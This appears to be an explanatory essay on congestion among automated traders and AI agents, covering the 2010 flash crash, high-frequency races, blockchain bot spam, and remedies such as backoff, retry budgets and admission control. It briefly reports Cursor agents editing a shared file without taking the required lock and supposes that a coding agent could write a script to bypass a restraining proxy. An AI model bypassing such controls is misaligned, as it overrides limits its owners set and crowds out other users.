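Traders were nervous about European government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m., the standing offers to buy E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

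High-frequency traders probably bought the first batch of contracts. These firms use programs that trade very quickly, and they seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, mostly buying and reselling. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed those it had already sold. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

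The program's own sales also counted towards the volume that set its next sales. If each contract it sells changes hands h times within a minute, selling s contracts adds hs to the volume and 0.09hs to the next minute's sales. Once h exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, each contract sold adds more than one contract to the next minute's sales. An h of 11 is plausible, since high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 and ended up with only about 200 more than before. But these totals don't show how much of the trading the program's sales caused.

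In those seconds the price dropped by another 1.7%. The standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

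A second shortage was developing in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell quickly, and staff at each firm had to decide whether to continue. They worried about faulty data, trades that the exchanges might later cancel, and some disaster they hadn't heard of yet. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving, including many that small investors had set to trigger if a price fell. Some of these orders met no real buyer and matched placeholder bids of a penny, which market makers had posted only to meet their obligation to quote a price.

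More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening but let trades with smaller price moves stand, so an investor who had sold at half price was left with the loss. This crush-like harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the original sale.

### How far the crash resembles a crowd at a door

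The selling program looks much like a person pushing at an exit, because it did not respond to the signal that should have slowed it down and sold more aggressively as conditions got worse. Gershenson and Helbing speculate that high-frequency trading may be one of the places where faster is slower.

Hurrying did get the fund out sooner, though. In an earlier sale of at least the same size, the fund had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This sale took about 20 minutes, but the fund got worse prices because it hurried, and other people bore part of the loss.

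The number of trades rose during the crash, whereas the flow through a blocked door falls. The crash was more like the server in the earlier example, which kept sending answers to clients that had stopped waiting. If the useful work of a market is to move contracts to people who want to keep them, less than 1% of the high-frequency trading in those 14 seconds was useful.

The biggest difference from a crowded doorway is that the market's capacity to absorb sales shrank. Offers to buy fell from $2.65 billion to $58 million in 15 minutes as buyers withdrew. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterward, more than twice as fast as before, yet prices climbed. Selling pressure alone therefore can't explain the fall, and the return of buyers mattered more than the pace of selling.

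The five-second halt in the E-Mini may have brought buyers back, and the regulators' staff took it as evidence that pausing a market can work. But this was one event with nothing to compare it to, and the price might have turned anyway. The halt stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' private pauses in the share market took away buyers while sell orders kept coming. Share prices went on falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover.

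US regulators responded with a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Halts also block trades that people have good reason to make. Taiwan's exchange has shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that long ones kept them from rebalancing their portfolios during sell-offs, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*. Analysts there warned of bigger price swings.

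### Why traders pay to be a few microseconds faster

On a normal day, automated traders compete to be first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes this to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) describes a race among N equally fast trading firms that all see the same news. One firm has an offer in the order book at a price that the news has just made wrong. It rushes to cancel the offer while the other N − 1 firms rush to trade against it. The order in which their messages arrive is random, so the firm loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or 90% with ten firms. Market makers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for everyone.

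Suppose ten firms equally share $1 million a year from races to trade first, and a faster connection costs $80,000. The first firm to buy one wins every race, and the other nine get nothing unless they buy one too. Once all ten have one, each wins $100,000 again but has spent $80,000. Each firm's purchase was sensible, but together they spent $800,000 without increasing their winnings. This resembles Braess's shortcut, where each driver gained by switching but all of them arrived later.

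Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted these races using exchange messages, which include failed attempts and so show the losers as well as the winner. For shares in the FTSE 100, the main London index, they found about one race a minute per share. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. The average race was worth only half of the smallest possible price step. Across all trading, this works like a tax of half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and adds up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The paper estimates that a market without such races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

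Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, then matches them all at once at a single price. Suppose the interval is one second and one firm is ten microseconds faster than the rest. Its lead helps only if news arrives in the last ten microseconds before the auction, which is 1/100,000 of the interval. If news arrives earlier, the market maker has time to correct its price. If several firms still want to trade against an old offer, the one willing to pay the most gets it, so they compete on price instead of speed.

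### The dispute over batch auctions

Taiwan provides an unusually good test in reverse, because its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. A study by Indriawan and colleagues and Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached opposite conclusions about how the switch affected investors' costs. Citadel Securities is a large market maker whose business depends on continuous markets.

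| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2019 to July 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Measure of trading cost | Gap between the price paid and the midpoint of the best offers | Size of price movements over two minutes |
| Trading cost after the switch | Higher | Lower |
| Trading volume after the switch | Higher | Higher |

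Indriawan and colleagues use the better measure because they look at what traders paid, whereas price movements over two minutes can shrink for reasons that have little to do with trading costs. Citadel Securities also overstates some of its results. It reports that volume rose by 15% relative to Hong Kong, but it got this figure by subtracting one growth rate (80%) from another (95%). Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 gives a relative rise of about 8%. The same correction reduces its 18% fall in volatility to 16%. The pandemic began in the same weeks as the new system, which complicates both studies.

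Some evidence favors continuous trading, however. Citadel Securities found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, which matters to anyone with a large order. In Indriawan and colleagues' data, the extra cost appeared mainly in heavily traded shares. In the least traded shares, market makers lost more to faster traders but charged less for everything else, and the two effects cancelled out.

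Batch auctions also face objections in principle. Traders can't see a firm price and take it. They have to send an order and wait to learn whether it went through, which makes it harder to correct a mispricing between two markets. Because arrival time doesn't count, the auction also needs another way to divide shares among orders at the same price. If it divides them in proportion to the size of each order, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want, much as the agents did in the race for computing power.

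Exchanges have their own reason to resist batch auctions, because they earn money on trading volume and the races add to it. Indriawan and colleagues point out that Cboe was the only US exchange operator that had obtained approval for batch auctions. The approval was for one of its smaller exchanges, and Cboe planned to keep continuous trading alongside the auctions.

### When the race clogs the network

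A trader that loses a race to make a trade on a stock exchange loses money but barely slows the exchange's computers. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, attempts to trade use the same limited capacity as completed trades, so competition among traders also congests the network.

The blockchain Solana stopped for seven hours on 30 April 2022. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) attributes the outage to bots that were trying to buy a new digital collectible. The seller had set a fixed price, and the item went to whoever asked first, so the bots had reason to send as many requests as possible. They sent six million transactions a second. The computers that run the network vote to agree on its contents, and too few votes got through. Each computer then had to keep more and more competing versions of the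 ledger until it ran out of memory and crashed. Restarting the machines didn't help because they still had more versions to sort out than they could handle, so the operators had to restart the whole network by hand.

Several of the failures from the first section occurred together here. Useful throughput fell to zero, the lost votes were messages the system couldn't do without, and the trouble continued after a reboot. The episode is also the closest example of faster-is-slower in a live market, since the bots' extra effort left all of them with nothing for seven hours. The bots weren't language models, and the only ability they needed was to repeat themselves. A descending-price auction, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys, would have removed most of the reason to hurry.

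#### Why extra capacity filled up with bots

Outages are the extreme case. On several cheaper networks, bots have used up a large part of the capacity every day. They look for price differences between trading venues, but other people's pending trades are private, so they can't see an opportunity in advance. Instead they send transactions blindly, each of which checks prices when it runs and trades only if there is a profit. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examines one bot that made about 350 failed attempts for each success. One successful trade earned it 12 cents. Counting the failures, each success took about 650 times as much computing as the trade itself needed. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from getting a transaction into the right place in the ledger.)

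Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain how many such attempts to expect. In their basic model anyone can send them, transactions run in random order, and the first attempt to follow the trade that creates an opportunity wins it. With one opportunity worth r and n attempts, each attempt wins with probability 1/(n + 1). If an attempt costs a fee c, bots keep adding more until the expected winnings only just cover the fee:

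n = r/c − 1.

When bots compete for a $1 opportunity and each attempt has a one-cent fee, they make 99 attempts in total and spend everything they win on fees. If the fee drops to a tenth of a cent, they make 999 attempts.

Competition causes most of this traffic. A single operator facing the one-cent fee would send only nine attempts, because a tenth would add less than a cent to its expected winnings. Two equal rivals would send about 50 between them. Flashbots found that two operators accounted for over 80% of this traffic on Base, a large network built on the Ethereum blockchain, so free entry may not describe the real market well.

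The formula shows why adding capacity can relieve congestion less than it would in an ordinary queue. More capacity makes transactions cheaper, which brings more attempts by automated traders. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput from 15 million to about 26 million units of computing work a second, but according to Flashbots the part left for everyone else stayed at roughly 12 million.

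Flashbots overstates the problem when it concludes that this activity has become the main limit on the growth of blockchains. It is building the auction it recommends as the solution, and its own data show other use growing again after February. Wang and colleagues studied a longer period, from March 2024 to early 2025, and found that speculative transactions took about half of the added capacity. Their model predicts that the bots' share levels off as genuine demand grows. Estimates of the share vary with the period and the definition. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* puts it at 51% on Base but only 7% on Arbitrum, a rival network, in the first quarter of 2025. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts it at about a quarter on each network for the whole year.

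Base then did the opposite, cutting its capacity target by 29% in June 2025. Over the next month, bots' use fell by 34% and other users' by 24%. But bots had accounted for only 37% of the total before the cut, so other users lost more capacity in total. Raising the minimum fee looks more promising. Base did this in steps, and bots' average daily use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, though Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed.

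Another approach is to have bots bid for the right to take an opportunity, so that most losing bids drop out before the network has to process them. Ethereum's main network already works this way, and Flashbots has proposed something similar for cheaper networks. Flashbots acknowledges that a fair auction takes time, which limits how quickly the network can add new blocks of transactions. Batch auctions in share trading also impose a short wait to reduce waste.

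High transaction volume also affects people who never trade. Several services that let the public search Base's records, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free access for programs because the volume had made it too expensive to provide.

### Shopping agents in a simulated market

All the traders described so far followed fairly simple programs. The evidence on language models as buyers comes mainly from simulation. In the live traffic that Rijo reported, less than 2% of agents' requests reached a checkout.

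Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an artificial market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The best models achieved near-optimal results for customers, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked ideally. Results got sharply worse as the market grew. The decline may not be congestion, since a shopper with more offers can choose badly even when nothing is overloaded.

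Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. This advantage came from the buyers' own behaviour, whereas on a stock exchange the advantage of speed comes from the rule about order of arrival.

If real shopping agents behave like this, businesses will have the same reason as trading firms to pay for speed, and they will also have a reason to send offers before anyone asks for them. The simulation doesn't show that they would. The fix would be simpler than on an exchange, which has to change its rules for everyone. A shopping agent could collect offers for a minute before comparing them, and its user probably wouldn't notice the wait.

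## Rules for the individual agent

A shopping agent can wait a minute before comparing offers without any change to the market's rules. Engineers have developed several rules for networks and servers that a program can likewise follow on its own. Each prevents a particular failure but has a drawback for the program, usually a delay.

### Waiting before trying again

In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three crashed when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The other eight finished because their requests happened to be far enough apart. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all 11 finish.

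The standard remedy for such collisions is backoff with jitter: a program waits longer after each failure, by a partly random time, before it tries again. In a common version, a program that has failed k times in a row waits for a random time between zero and

min(cap, base × 2ᵏ).

The base is a short time, such as one second, and the cap stops the limit from growing indefinitely. The limit doubles because the program can't know how many others are competing with it. Jacobson writes that in the general case nothing slower than exponential growth will work.

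Doubling alone doesn't separate programs that failed together. Suppose the booking service refuses 1,000 agents at once during a brief fault. It then accepts 100 requests in each second and refuses the rest. If every agent waits exactly 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, they all return together, and the service is idle between waves. If each agent instead picks one of the next 2 seconds at random, then one of the next 4, then one of the next 8, the results are very different:

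| | Everyone waits the full time | Everyone picks a random second |
|---|---|---|
| Agents served within 6 seconds | 200 | 600 |
| Agents served within 14 seconds | 300 | About 970 |
| Last agent served | After 34 minutes | Within about 40 seconds |
| Repeated requests in total | 5,500 | About 2,350 |

Capping the wait at 32 seconds would cut the 34 minutes to just under four, but agents would still send 5,500 repeated requests.

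The random part of the wait before a retry has to span a wide range. Agyemang and colleagues double the wait after each failure but add a random time no longer than the base wait, so agents that have failed five times still return almost together. Once the wait reaches the cap, their formula adds no randomness. This matters little for 11 agents but would matter for 1,000.

Backoff works well for short spikes but much less reliably for long overloads. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains that delaying work helps in the long run only if it reduces the total amount of work. An agent that does its tasks one at a time sends fewer requests when it has to wait, because it starts the next task later. But if 150 new agents arrive every second at a service that can complete 100 requests per second, their first attempts alone exceed its capacity, however long the refused agents wait before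 retrying. One agent that starts many subtasks in parallel has the same effect as many new agents arriving. Postponed retries can also delay recovery, because they form a hidden queue.

#### Staggering scheduled tasks

Programs can synchronise even when nothing has failed. In *Jitter*, Brooker (2015) describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which machines sending periodic messages over a network gradually synchronised, until the researchers added randomness. The Amazon Builders' Library reports that clients often send requests in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. When Amazon's engineers worked with clients to spread these requests out, the same work needed less server capacity, though the article doesn't say how much less.

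Claude Code, a coding agent, can repeat a task on a schedule. To stagger these tasks, Anthropic delays most of them by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. If 1,000 users schedule an hourly task for the same minute, spreading the delays evenly would start one task every 1.8 seconds. A task that runs at regular intervals gets the same delay each time. Amazon also uses fixed delays for scheduled work, because engineers can trace an overload more easily if it follows a pattern.

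This makes tasks less punctual. A one-time reminder set for the hour or half hour can run up to 90 seconds early, so Anthropic suggests choosing another minute when the timing matters. Tasks that run every five minutes are exempt from the delay and start 15 seconds sooner, because a stored copy of the prompt would otherwise expire between runs.

### Finding a fair rate

Besides backing off after failures, an agent that sends a steady stream of requests has to choose a rate, usually without knowing the service's capacity or how many others are using it. Under additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the agent raises its rate by a fixed amount while the service keeps up with requests and cuts it by a fixed fraction when the service is overloaded. Jacobson's version for the internet allows one more packet in transit each round trip and halves that limit after a loss.

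Suppose two agents share a service that can complete 100 requests a second. Agent A starts at 70 requests a second and agent B at 10. Each raises its rate by 5 every round, and both halve their rates whenever the total exceeds 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| First overload | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| Second overload | 67.5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Third overload | 58.8 | 43.8 | 15 |
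| Fourth overload | 54.4 | 46.9 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference unchanged, and halving both rates halves it, so the rates become equal even though neither agent knows the other's rate. If both agents instead subtracted a fixed amount after an overload, the difference would stay at 60. If they used multiplication to increase their rates as well as to reduce them, A would always send seven times as much as B.

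Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, prove this for any number of users. They measure fairness as

F = (Σx)² / (nΣx²),

where x is each user's rate and n is the number of users. F is 1 when all rates are equal and 1/n when one user has everything. In the example it rises from 0.64 to 0.99 by the fourth overload. Multiplying all rates by the same number leaves F unchanged, so the improvement has to come from the additive step. That step belongs in the increase. An agent that halved its rate and then added 5 would speed up from 4 to 7 when the service needed it to slow down.

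This rule leaves some capacity unused. In the example, the total drops to about half of capacity after each overload and then climbs back, so by the third cycle the service is doing about 77% of the work it could. A smaller cut would waste less but take longer to equalise the rates.

The proof also assumes that users cooperate, receive the same signal and react at the same time. Chiu and Jain warn that they can't guarantee convergence if feedback reaches users at very different speeds. A language model that reasons for 30 seconds between requests doesn't react at the same time as a script that responds within milliseconds.

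Jacobson tested the rule on four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5 and one got 0.5, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and almost no capacity was wasted. The shares were still unequal, at 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 kilobytes a second, because two of the receiving machines ran older software that confirmed packets in larger batches. The test is therefore much better evidence that the rule prevents waste than that it produces equal shares.

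### Limiting retries and abandoning lost work

A retry budget limits how many requests an agent may repeat. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulates a version in which each success adds a fraction of a token, such as a tenth, to a limited store, and each retry uses a whole token. With a tenth of a token per success, an agent can make at most one retry for every ten successes over time. If nothing succeeds, its retries stop once the store is empty.

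With a retry budget, the server in the earlier example could have recovered from its five-second stall. It received 80 requests a second and could complete 100, but it never recovered because clients tried each request up to three times. Suppose ten clients send all the requests and each starts with ten tokens. They can add only 100 retries, so about 500 requests are waiting when the server resumes. With room for 20 extra requests a second, it is answering on time again after about 20 seconds.

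If 1,000 agents send the same traffic and each starts with ten tokens, they have 10,000 retries between them. They keep retrying for about a minute, and the server then needs more than seven minutes to catch up. Brooker found the same weakness when he divided a fixed amount of traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, because the small clients used up their tokens too slowly. Agents are often numerous and short-lived, so a retry budget is likely to work better if all of a company's agents share it. The drawback is that some requests will fail when one more attempt would have saved them.

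Even with a budget, several layers of software can each retry the same failure. Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at only one layer, at least for operations that use few resources. In the earlier travel example, where the agent, the tool and the booking service each made up to four attempts, this would cut the maximum number of database calls per request from 64 to four. When the top layer retries, however, the layers below have to repeat any work they had already finished.

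A circuit breaker goes further and temporarily stops calls to a failing service. In the version by Agyemang and colleagues, it opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It then rejects every new request immediately for ten seconds before letting one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

A circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it can also slow recovery, because the service may still be able to handle some of the requests that the breaker blocks. An agent that sends few requests can also easily misjudge the failure rate. Suppose a service fails 20% of its requests and each agent's breaker opens at 50%. About 3 agents in 1,000 would stop calling by mistake if each judged by 20 requests, compared with 58 in 1,000 if each judged by five. Brooker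 simulated a milder breaker, which blocks only retries, and found that it began to open at around half the intended failure rate.

Agents can also avoid waste by sending a deadline with each request. If an agent needs an answer within three seconds and its travel tool has already used one, the tool gives the booking service a limit of two seconds. Any program that receives the request after the deadline can discard it, which the stalled server in the earlier example failed to do. The deadline has to be sensible, though. Amazon's engineers often decide what share of requests they can accept timing out wrongly, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout so that only that share takes longer.

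Retrying can also repeat an action that already succeeded, such as a booking, since an agent that gets no answer can't tell whether its request went through. A request is safe to repeat, or idempotent, if sending it again has no further effect. To make a booking request idempotent, the agent can attach a unique code and reuse it for every attempt, so the service recognises the repeat and returns the original result. This prevents double bookings unless the agent loses track of its first attempt and starts again with a new code, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests.

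### Locks that expire

Backoff won't release a lock that another agent has forgotten to release. A common remedy is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. AWS recommends leases for long-running work. Where conflicts are rare and repeating a failed change takes little work, it recommends rejecting a change if the data has been modified since the agent read it, which is the method Cursor adopted in place of its locked file.

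If the program that runs an agent automatically renews the agent's lease on a lock, the lock expires when the program crashes, but not when the model finishes its work without releasing it. A maximum holding time would free the lock in that case, but a slow agent might still be working when its lock expires. The service then needs to check whether anything has changed before it accepts the slow agent's work, or two agents could overwrite each other's changes.

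If all agents acquire resources in the same fixed order, such as flights before hotels, they avoid deadlock without anyone having to set a timeout. But agents need to know early what they will need. An agent that has reserved a hotel and then discovers that it needs another flight has to either give up the room and start again or break the rule.

### Ants that stay idle and robots that turn back

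These rules slow an agent down after trouble starts, but some members of a group can instead do very little from the outset. In *Collective clog control* (2018), Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues watched groups of about 30 fire ants spend 48 hours digging tunnels only about one ant's length across. Between 22% and 31% of the ants never entered the tunnel, and 30% of the ants did 70% of the work, according to Georgia Tech's *More Workers Working Might Not Get More Work Done*. In the first three hours, ants turned back without soil on 18% to 26% of trips, often because the digging site was crowded.

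When the researchers removed the five busiest ants, the others dug more and the group's output didn't fall, so the busiest ants weren't specialists. But nobody made the idle ants work harder to see whether the tunnel would clog, so the evidence that idleness helps comes from simulations and robots.

In the simulations, ants that shared the work unequally dug further in a narrow tunnel than ants that all worked equally hard. The division of work mattered less in wider tunnels. A simplified model of a tunnel one ant wide shows why. Only the first ant can reach the end, and any ants behind it block its way out.

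Aguilar and colleagues then built digging robots and put up to four of them in a tunnel three robots wide. Constant digging worked best with three robots, but a fourth caused jams. Two other rules did better with four. Under one, the robots entered the tunnel with unequal probabilities based on the ants' behaviour, which made jams less common. Under the other, a robot turned back if it hadn't reached the digging site within a set time, which made jams shorter. Georgia Tech reports that the first rule used the least energy.

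This is good evidence that restraint can raise a group's output, but only once the group is large enough to jam. With three robots, either rule would have slowed the work.

Simulated ants could also find an efficient division of work without a leader. When each ant entered less often after turning back empty-handed, the group soon settled into an unequal workload like that of the real ants. This is a form of backoff, but it produced a few busy workers and many idle ones instead of equal shares. A colony benefits no matter which ant digs, but if each agent works for a different user, the users of the idle agents get nothing.

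### Whether agents will comply

An agent that follows these rules can get less capacity than one that ignores them. Suppose agent A in the two-agent example sends 80 requests a second and never slows down, while agent B follows the rule. B repeatedly climbs to just over 20, causes an overload and halves its rate, so it averages about 15, less than a fifth of A's rate. The Amazon Builders' Library similarly calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances.

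Sending aggressively can hurt the sender. The eager sender in Jacobson's earlier recordings delivered less than half as much as the restrained one, so its owner had a selfish reason to change the software. But much of that loss came from poor timing. Jacobson notes that the old senders in the test with four transfers could have filled the link if they had repeated only the lost packets. Their behaviour would then have been antisocial without hurting them as a group. A more capable agent might likewise learn to use shared infrastructure aggressively without wasting its own effort, which would remove the selfish reason for restraint.

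#### Rules in prompts and rules in code

An owner who wants an agent to show restraint may not be able to rely on a prompt alone. Lin reports that some of Cursor's agents changed the shared file without taking the lock, but still concludes that prompts affected the agents' behaviour more than the choice of model or the surrounding software. A prompt can work very well. The simulated philosophers, for example, stopped deadlocking once their prompt gave them a fixed order for picking up forks.

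However, the effect of a prompt is hard to predict. In a controlled version of the two-server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues used a 69-word text to tell agents that a failed server might recover. When the status report was compact, about 1% of the agents tried that server. With the same text and a more detailed report, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it. The text gave no order, so the agents weren't disobeying. But an operator who tested the text with only one report layout could have badly misjudged its effect with the other.

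Code can apply a rule without relying on the model to follow it. According to a 2023 update to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015), most of the software kits that programmers use to call AWS now support backoff with jitter. Agyemang and colleagues put their rules in a proxy, a program that relays the agents' requests, so the agents didn't have to change. The proxy combined retries and a circuit breaker with a limit on simultaneous requests, which it raised by half a request at a time and halved after errors or long delays.

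The tests of the proxy used simulated agents that called an imitation of a model provider. In tests with ten or more agents, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without the proxy, and at most 18% failed with it. These results overstate the benefit for agents that already retry, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them. Runs with the proxy also took longer overall, because agents that would otherwise have failed early kept running.

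Retrying was the most important part of the proxy. In a test with 11 agents, 82% still failed when the proxy only limited simultaneous requests. This doesn't contradict the evidence that retries prolong overloads, because the imitation provider mostly refused requests above a set rate or at random, rather than slowing down as requests piled up. Waiting and trying again is the right response to such refusals.

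A proxy restrains only the agents behind it, so it can keep one company's agents from colliding with each other but can't stop another company's agents from crowding them out. Coding agents can also run their own programs, so an agent could write a script that bypasses the proxy unless its owner blocks other routes.

#### The internet as a precedent

The internet has relied for decades on senders slowing down voluntarily. Jacobson's group added its rules to Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, so people who used it didn't have to decide whether to slow down. The rule for adjusting the sending rate took three lines of code. With agents, two companies' products send 89% of the agent requests in the traffic data from the first section. If those companies built the rules into their code, most agents would follow them by default.

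The precedent has limits that Jacobson recognised at the time. He wrote that senders can keep total traffic within capacity but can't ensure fair shares, because only the machines where traffic meets have enough information for that. He expected those machines to drop most of the packets from a sender that took too much. He also noted that even exponential backoff can't guarantee stability with an unlimited number of users, a problem that the internet of 1988 did not yet have. Brooker writes that backoff works for internet connections today because relatively few compete at any one point, and each sends less when it slows down.

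Internet senders usually compete for a share of capacity, so one that slows down still gets its data through later. But an agent trying to buy the last concert ticket may get nothing if it waits, which gives its user a strong reason to switch to a more aggressive agent. Default rules for slowing down could therefore work well for searches and other routine requests, where a delay of a few seconds matters little. When a scarce item goes to the fastest agent, voluntary restraint is unlikely to last unless the service enforces it or stops rewarding speed.

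## Controls on the shared system

Admission control means deciding which requests may enter a system and refusing or delaying the rest. Unlike backoff, which a service can't impose on other people's agents, it also works on agents that don't limit their own requests.

### Limits at the entrance

A token bucket limits how fast one sender may go but still allows short bursts. The service keeps a count of tokens for each sender, adds r tokens a second up to a maximum of B, and removes one for every request. When the count is too low, the service delays the request, refuses it or gives it low priority. In any period of t seconds, a sender can therefore get at most

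rt + B

requests through. Suppose the booking service gives each of its 1,000 agents one token every ten seconds and a bucket that holds five. An agent that has been idle for a minute can send five requests at once, then one every ten seconds.

Together these limits allow 100 requests a second, which is exactly the service's capacity. But the bursts add up as well as the rates, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. If every agent uses a full bucket the moment tickets go on sale, 5,000 requests arrive at once, which is 50 seconds of work. Such bursts are a realistic worry because agents' requests tend to be correlated, according to *SAGA* (2026), which presents a scheduler for model servers. The service therefore needs a limit on total requests as well as on each agent's.

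Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes token buckets in production, with an extra rule that limits sudden growth. Each minute, a customer's use of a model can rise at most one step above its recent peak. If that peak were 100,000 tokens a minute and the step 50,000, the customer would need four minutes to reach 300,000. A refusal usually includes the number of seconds to wait, and the agent should add jitter to that time.

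Fair queueing divides capacity among senders without fixing a rate for each, by keeping a separate queue for each sender and serving the queues in turn. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) developed it from a suggestion by Nagle in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*. If three owners each have a queue and want 20, 60 and 200 requests a second from a service that can complete 100, they get 20, 40 and 40, because the first owner's unused share goes to the other two. Token buckets that capped each owner at a third of capacity would leave about 13 requests a second unused.

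Fair queueing removes most of the reward for sending extra requests, because the owner who asks for 200 gets no more than they would by asking for 60. In the earlier example, an agent that slowed down averaged 15 requests a second while a rival sent 80. Under fair queueing, it could have averaged 50.

Some requests take more work than others, as Wikimedia found with its crawlers. In *From Static Rate Limiting to Adaptive Traffic Management in Airbnb's Key-Value Store*, Airbnb describes measuring each request by the rows and bytes it reads and the time it takes. Anthropic's limits on most input similarly exclude stored text that the model can reuse. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% are already stored.

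#### Which requests to drop

Load shedding means refusing some requests during an overload so that the rest finish on time. Airbnb refuses less important requests first, so customer support and safety requests still get quick answers when capacity runs short. Shedding works only if refusing a request takes much less work than answering it.

The order in which a server handles requests also affects how many it answers in time. Suppose it receives 120 requests a second but can complete only 100, and agents stop waiting after three seconds without cancelling their requests. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, the backlog reaches 300 after 15 seconds, and from then on every answer comes too late. If it always takes the newest request, it answers about 100 of every 120, nearly all within a fraction of a second, and never reaches the other 20.

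If a service handles the newest requests first, an agent can jump to the front by sending its request again. The service has to recognise repeats, or it will reward the resending that prolongs overloads. Newest-first order suits searches better than concert ticket sales, where whoever arrives first expects to be served first.

#### Metering a motorway or a venue

Motorway engineers control admission with traffic lights on the entry ramps. In the earlier example with 2,100 arrivals an hour, the capacity drop made the queue grow by 300 cars an hour instead of 100. If the lights admit only 2,000 cars an hour, the other 100 wait on the ramps. The lights save time because they prevent the capacity drop. At a bottleneck where capacity doesn't drop, they would only move the waiting from the road to the ramps.

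A service can hold back requests more safely than stewards can hold back people at the gate of a full venue. Stopping people at the gate prevents a crush inside, but they can form a dangerous crowd outside. A queue of requests doesn't carry that danger, though a long one still takes up memory.

A meter also has to be placed before the bottleneck. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a home router that accepts 2 megabits a second for one user while someone sends that user 8. The router discards three quarters of the data, but only after all of it has crossed the crowded link. Similarly, a website that refuses agents at its own server cannot relieve congestion on the connection leading to it.

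### Too many agents on one model server

Agents that visit different websites may still run on the same model servers. An agent calls its model many times during a task and resends most of the conversation each time. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the server keeps its intermediate results in a cache. When too many agents are active, the cache discards some agents' results while those agents are using a tool, and the server has to recompute them the next time they call the model.

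*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that cache pressure can lead to a self-sustaining overload. The study replayed recorded agent tasks on a real server, with an average of 3.3 new tasks a minute. When arrivals rose by a third for ten minutes, the server recovered within twenty minutes, but when they doubled for ten minutes, it didn't recover in the following hour. For tasks that started in that hour, useful throughput was 17 tasks an hour, compared with 138 without the surge. The server still completed 80% as many model calls as it did without the surge, so a count of calls would have hidden most of the slowdown.

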